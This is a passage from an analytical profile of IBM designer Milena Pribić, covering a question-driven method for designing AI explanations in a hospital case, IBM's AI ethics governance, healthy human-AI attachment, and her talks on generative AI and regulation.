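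The last two can conflict, because a good explanation should make a doctor less confident in a wrong prediction. In the 2020 study, Liao had already distinguished between helping people trust an AI the right amount and simply getting them to trust it more.

Designers and engineers then met several times to choose the techniques. Pribić thought this kind of contact was essential. She said on Reddit that designers don't need a data scientist's skills, but should understand AI well enough to "have a conversation with the data scientist". She discussed collaboration again in a 2023 talk.

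The team answered "why" questions by showing how much each feature contributed to the patient's risk, reusing code from an earlier project instead of LIME or SHAP. It chose the Contrastive Explanation Method for questions about reducing the risk. It answered questions about data with a pop-up panel on the training data, including what was missing from it.

The team's weakest answer was about performance. The doctors and nurses had asked which patients the model worked worse for. The engineers doubted that a general description of its limitations would be useful, so the team showed the uncertainty of each prediction instead. One designer in the 2020 interviews had already called a confidence percentage "a stupid and hard to use metric". A model can also make wrong predictions with high confidence about a kind of patient it has rarely seen.

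The first design for reducing risk listed the features that, if changed, would lower the patient's score the most, including past emergency visits and mood disorders. A doctor can't undo an emergency visit, and the list gave no advice on how to change any of the features. When the designers checked it against the requirement for actionable next steps, they remembered a participant who had said, "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July", and who wanted plausible advice at a reasonable cost.

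The engineers changed the algorithm so it no longer suggested features nobody could change. With help from healthcare experts, the team also linked common risk factors to actions a doctor could take. "Pneumonia risk" led to information about the vaccine and a way to order it, and "smoking" led to support for quitting.

This is the best evidence for the process, because a reason an interviewee gave led to a change in the algorithm. The revision still leaves a medical problem, because the Contrastive Explanation Method finds changes that would lower the model's score but might not lower the patient's real risk. Separate medical evidence supports vaccines and quitting smoking, but it might not support other suggestions.

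The case shows that a well-equipped team can use the process. The team included several researchers in explainable AI, and two of the paper's authors worked on the question analysis. Nobody designed a second version with another method for comparison, and the paper reports no patient outcomes. The same nine people gave feedback on a prototype, but the final system and the last round of user research stayed confidential. The praise in the paper comes from designers and engineers who had helped develop the method and who all worked at the same company.

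The case also didn't test whether users' questions could change a team's choice of model, because the neural network was already in place, chosen for its performance. Liao and colleagues say that such questions could lead a team to choose a simpler model that is easier to explain, and that choice could matter more than any the hospital team made.

In their second case, on software for analysing crime, the team had finished the work on users' needs but had not yet matched questions to techniques. The software's users also configured their own models, and the nine categories didn't cover their questions about that process and the data it required.

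For teams with little access to users, the paper suggests using the list of 50 questions as a checklist, which they can even complete alone. This is practical but weakens the method. Because the list came from designers, a team could finish the question analysis without anyone having asked a user anything.

### Later research

Later researchers have worked on parts of the same problem. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) uses interviews with doctors and teachers to catalogue the actions they take and the information they need to take them. Such a catalogue might have revealed the emergency-visit problem before anyone drew a screen. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) reports that usable processes covering explanation design from end to end are still lacking, and proposes a new one with an imagined example. The IBM process had evidently not become standard four years after the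 paper describing it.

Language models now let users type their own questions. *SimXAI* (2026) turns the question bank from the 2020 study into 11 functions, one that retrieves a prediction and ten that answer questions about it. When a user asks something in ordinary words, a language model picks the function to run. This extends the question bank to chat, but it doesn't test the four-step process.

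*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) describes an experiment in which 306 people worked on loan approvals. Some had a language-model assistant to explain the AI's output, and others had a fixed dashboard or a rule-based chatbot. The language model's explanations were persuasive and increased people's engagement and their trust in the AI. That increased trust would satisfy the hospital team's requirement for confidence, but it doesn't show that people got better at spotting wrong predictions. The paper proposes using language models to argue against the AI's explanations as well as translate them.

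## Public views and the role of design principal, 2020 to 2026

Pribić's methods are based on her belief that a designer can change how an AI system treats people. She explained why she believes this in her 2020 interview with All Tech Is Human and her 2021 question session on Reddit. After that she spoke mostly at design conferences, and by then she was the link between IBM's designers and its AI Ethics Board.

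### Relationships, values and disclosure

"If you're working with AI, you're a relationship designer," Pribić told All Tech Is Human, adding that the job is to make sure the relationship is healthy. Adam Cutler, her co-author on Everyday Ethics, had been arguing since 2018 that people who work with AI are designing relationships. Her idea that designers should keep those relationships healthy came from her experience with Watson Tutor.

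When the interviewer asked which questions were still open, Pribić named the balance of power between people and AI, and how to define it for different uses. She said people are "full of contradictions" about what makes any relationship healthy, and she didn't claim to know what a healthy relationship with a machine looks like. She consulted anthropologists, moral philosophers and researchers who study trust about the problem, and wanted people from these fields as main collaborators on AI projects.

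In an answer about COVID-19, Pribić worried about how to protect people from the virus without subjecting them to excessive surveillance, and she criticised those who expected technology alone to solve the crisis. She said AI is "initially an empty vessel" and means nothing without the context and values that people give it. She thought designers had a lot of power over those values and should use it to benefit their users.

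This description fits Watson Tutor well, since people prepared most of what it said. It fits a system trained on large amounts of data less well, because training can introduce values that nobody chose, as the hotel team in Everyday Ethics discovered. It fits worse still when a designer builds on another company's general-purpose model. The designer still decides a great deal, but the model already has some values built in. Clark and Kosinski (2021), in *What is AI ethics?*, an IBM explainer updated in April 2026, point out that companies can also deploy these models for uses far from those their makers intended.

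She was firmer about disclosure. She said bots should make clear that they are bots, a view she traced on Reddit to the few students who had mistaken the tutor for a human. In the same session she was cautious about systems that read people's emotions. Her own tutor had done a very mild version of this when it picked up signs of boredom in what students typed. Inferring a mood from a face or voice is very different, because the person may not have meant to communicate anything.

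### If everyone is accountable, who can stop a product?

"Every AI job is now an AI ethics job," Pribić told All Tech Is Human. She advised people hoping to change their own companies to start without waiting for permission. They could borrow exercises such as Kat Zhou's, and adapt Everyday Ethics or write their own guide. They could also look for colleagues with the same concerns and form an ethics community, which could start as a Slack channel.

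That is good advice for someone with no authority, because all of it takes little time or money and most of it needs no approval. But it only covers starting things. A designer can rewrite a tutor's replies in an afternoon, but cancelling the tutor takes someone who controls a budget. Also, when a whole team is accountable, each member can assume that somebody else will object.

On Reddit she distinguished accountability from liability. In ordinary use, liability determines who legally pays or faces a penalty when a product does harm, while accountability includes having to explain and answer for one's decisions. A designer might be accountable for a misleading consent screen even though the company is liable for it. The legal side is also unsettled, and Clark and Kosinski write that it is often unclear how a model's provider and the company deploying it should share responsibility for misuse.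 Neither idea resolves the question about stopping a product, because a person can be answerable for a system without having the power to withdraw it.

At IBM, that power is held well above the product team. The company's own descriptions and an outside account, *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (Green and Lim, 2021), give the following structure.

| Group | Who belongs to it | What it does |
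|---|---|---|
| Policy Advisory Committee | Some of IBM's most senior leaders | Oversees the board |
| AI Ethics Board | Senior leaders from across the company | Governs AI ethics, reviews uses of AI and makes decisions |
| Focal points | Employees with an official ethics role in their business unit | Support the unit and, with the board, review the risks of proposed uses |
| Advocacy Network | Volunteers | Promote ethical practice among colleagues |

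The board grew out of a group of 40 colleagues whom Francesca Rossi brought together after she joined IBM in 2015 to work on AI ethics. According to Green and Lim, the group's paper *Learning to trust AI systems* included a commitment to create such a board. IBM established the board in 2018, according to its *Balancing AI* (2024), but the board received its mandate in 2019, according to IBM's later retrospective. Both could be true if the board met before it had formal powers.

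IBM has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Board, and it now covers "other emerging technologies" as well as AI. Rossi co-chairs it with Betsy Greytok, according to IBM. In 2021 she led it with Christina Montgomery, then the chief privacy officer.

On paper, this supplies the enforcement that Everyday Ethics lacked. According to IBM's 2024 article, the board "directs and enforces AI-related initiatives and decisions". An IBM designer whose managers preferred revenue to fairness could presumably go to a focal point, who works closely with the board.

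It is harder to establish how often the board refuses anything. IBM did withdraw its general-purpose facial recognition software on ethical grounds in 2020, and its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote that the company would not condone the technology's use for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Clark and Kosinski, who recount this, do not attribute the decision to any particular body. A list of proposed uses that the board had rejected or changed would be much better evidence than any description of its powers.

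IBM quotes the co-chairs comparing governance to the brakes on a car, which "aren't there to stop us" but allow the company to drive faster. The metaphor doesn't help, because drivers can go fast when they know the brakes will stop the car.

Reviewing a use of AI while it is still a proposal makes sense, because the team has spent little and has few reasons to defend it. But some problems appear only once people use the product. Almost any committee would have thought a study aid that asks students about their sociology textbook was harmless. Students became attached to it as they used it, and the person writing its lines noticed. The best argument for Pribić's view that ethics belongs to every job is that people close to the product find problems a board can't foresee, though this helps only if they can reach the board and it is willing to act.

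### The design liaison

Providing that connection is part of Pribić's job as a liaison. She already had this role as an advisory designer, according to her biography for a webinar on digital ethics, *Breakout Session 9*. She was an advisory designer between 2019 and 2021, so the liaison role probably dates from 2021 or earlier. By 2023 IxDA described her as the "global Design liaison for AI Ethics", who ran exercises for teams and clients and wrote resources with researchers, designers and developers.

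Her title had changed to Design Principal, Ethical AI Practices, by 5 June 2024, when it appeared in Rosenfeld Media's *Designing with AI 2024 Program* (2024). ConveyUX places the job within IBM Software and lists "reusable patterns" among the things she creates with product teams.

A reusable pattern is a ready-made piece of interface that many products can adopt, such as a standard label for AI-written text. Patterns could reach more teams than her workshops did. A workshop influences the people who attend, and they may forget it under a deadline. If the label is already in the kit that every team uses, someone has to decide to leave it out.

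None of these biographies mentions her having a vote on the board or the authority to approve products. IBM's 2024 list of departments on the board includes research, legal, human resources, procurement and communications, but not design, although designers could be among the members from the business units. A liaison matters more if designers have no seat. She can take their problems to the board and bring its decisions back in a form they can use, but her influence depends on persuading people.

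Other companies also need this kind of translation. In research by IBM's Institute for Business Value, 79% of executives said AI ethics was important to their company's approach to AI, but fewer than 25% had put common AI ethics principles into practice. IBM has an interest in this finding because it sells software and consulting to close that gap, but the finding matches what Pribić had said about how easily people agree with a guide and go on as before.

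### Engagement and healthy attachment

Pribić wanted people to have healthy, lasting relationships with AI. "A healthy dynamic means continued interactions means improved technology over time," she told All Tech Is Human. The reasoning is that people keep using a system they trust, and their use helps its makers improve it.

But this doesn't work in reverse. A student may come back to a tutor because it explains things well or because they have stopped trying to answer anything without it, and usage figures don't show which. A team whose managers judge it on engagement will count both students as successes and may well design for the second, who comes back more often.

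A designer who wants to keep attachment healthy needs a measure that can go up when usage goes down. For an AI tutor, candidates include how well students answer questions a week later without the tutor, and whether they move on once they understand a topic. Managers would have to accept a fall in use as good news, which would be hard for a company that sells the product. The well-being metrics that Pribić was discussing with IEEE in 2021 at least have a similar aim.

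Telling people that they are talking to a machine doesn't solve the problem either. Rossi discussed this in a later IBM article about AI that seems conscious, written after OpenAI retired GPT-4 and some users mourned it. According to Rossi, they said they didn't want to lose "this model" because it had helped them through difficult situations. They grieved even though they knew it was software, since they called it a model. The article also describes ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist using simple pattern-matching. Many of its users felt that it understood them.

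Rossi advises developers to emphasise a chatbot's usefulness over its persona and to make it look like an assistant instead of a companion. She asks whether a chatbot should speak in the first person, apologise, express empathy or appear as an animated face. She told IBM that developers may have a good reason for each human-like feature, but that a chatbot that combines natural language, memory and empathy seems conscious even if nobody intended it.

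Watson Tutor would have had some trouble passing this test. Even its mildest correction, "That does not match with what I have", uses "I". "That does not match the reference answer" would be equally honest without suggesting that the tutor had a self. A designer could revise most of the tutor's lines this way, keeping the encouragement and the admissions of doubt but removing any hint of an inner life.

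That still might not be enough, because Rossi argues that features that are harmless separately can mislead in combination. A designer would have to test the whole conversation on people and ask them what they think they are talking to. Removing the warmth might also bring back the trolling.

The two women also had different users in mind. Rossi told IBM that its products go to workplaces, such as banks and government agencies, where training can remind people what the software is for. She admitted that it is "not that easy to train everybody" who uses a consumer chatbot. Pribić's users, college students revising alone with an online textbook, are closer to those consumers.

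IBM's designers have been less wary than Rossi of relationships between people and machines. According to IBM's guidance on designing for AI, "we must have and maintain meaningful relationships between humans and machines" if AI is to amplify humanity. Rossi thinks people shouldn't become so attached to a machine that losing it feels like losing a friend. Pribić uses the designers' vocabulary, but her worry about the tutor's students was much closer to Rossi's. Her position works only if "healthy" excludes some relationships, including some that are good for business. In 2020 she was still asking others how to tell which relationships are healthy.

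### Talks on collaboration, generative AI and policy

In 2023 Pribić discussed teamwork in *Rethinking collaboration for ethical AI practices*, a 35-minute talk for Interaction 23, the Interaction Design Association's conference in Zurich. The abstract criticises the "handoff mentality" of many AI teams, in which one group finishes its part and passes it to the next. According to the abstract, the talk would also include an IBM case study on explainability. The case isn't identified, but it may have been the hospital system from the question-driven design paper.

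Her clearest public appearance on generative AI was *Day 2 Panel* (2024), a panel on 5 June with the design strategist Sheryl Cababa and the web designer Ethan Marcotte. According to the organiser's summary, Pribić emphasised transparency and designing systems with the people they affect, and warned against accepting AI output blindly. The summary misspells all three speakers' names and does not attribute its quotations, so it is reliable only for the broad topics.

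In one of the unattributed remarks, a speaker said that AI systems have mostly stopped showing how confident they are, because generative AI is "inherently confident by design". The hospital system and Watson Tutor, from her earlier work, had both given users some sign of doubt. A chatbot that writes fluent sentences gives fewer of these cues, so a designer has to add them deliberately.

Marcotte raised a difficulty for Pribić's 2020 claim that designers have a lot of power over a system's values. He said AI was turning designers into supervisors or editors of its work and that they could lose their skills as a result, and he drew a parallel with recent strikes in creative industries. If he is right, designers may be losing some of the bargaining power they need to insist on fixing an ethical problem, because they are becoming easier to replace. The panel also discussed labour protections,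 which Everyday Ethics doesn't mention.

Pribić doesn't appear to have taken a public position on AI agents or on catastrophic risks from AI. When someone on Reddit asked her in 2021 about Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, she replied with a joke. She made this passing remark in an informal session before ChatGPT existed, so it isn't reliable evidence of her considered view of the danger, then or now.

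By 2025 Pribić was speaking about regulation, and on 27 February she gave a 45-minute talk, *Design Diplomacy*, at the ConveyUX conference. The abstract proposes that designers create patterns for transparency and explainability that go further than the law requires, learn how governance frameworks work, and perhaps "shape the very rules they interpret".

The law had changed a good deal since she started. According to IBM, few rules applied specifically to AI when its board received its mandate in 2019, and the European Union did not propose its AI Act until two years later. The Act came into force in 2024 and includes transparency requirements for AI-generated content. Some practices that Everyday Ethics had asked designers to adopt voluntarily were becoming legal requirements.

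There is a good case for involving designers when officials write such rules. A company can comply with a disclosure rule by printing the notice in pale grey type at the bottom of the screen, and designers know from watching people use software that people won't read it. They could help regulators require that users understand the notice, which is a harder but more useful standard.

The objection is that these designers work for the companies being regulated. Hagendorff's complaint about how company guidelines affect legislators applies here too, since a friendly expert from IBM could have the same effect. Regulators can reduce the risk by also hearing from users and from designers outside the industry, and by testing any proposed notice on people before adopting it.

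The schedule for that talk is also the latest dated source that lists Pribić as Design Principal, Ethical AI Practices, at IBM. Undated online profiles from Rosenfeld Media and ConveyUX describe her as the global design liaison to the "AI Ethics board", the body's former name. Whether she still held either role in late 2026 is unconfirmed.
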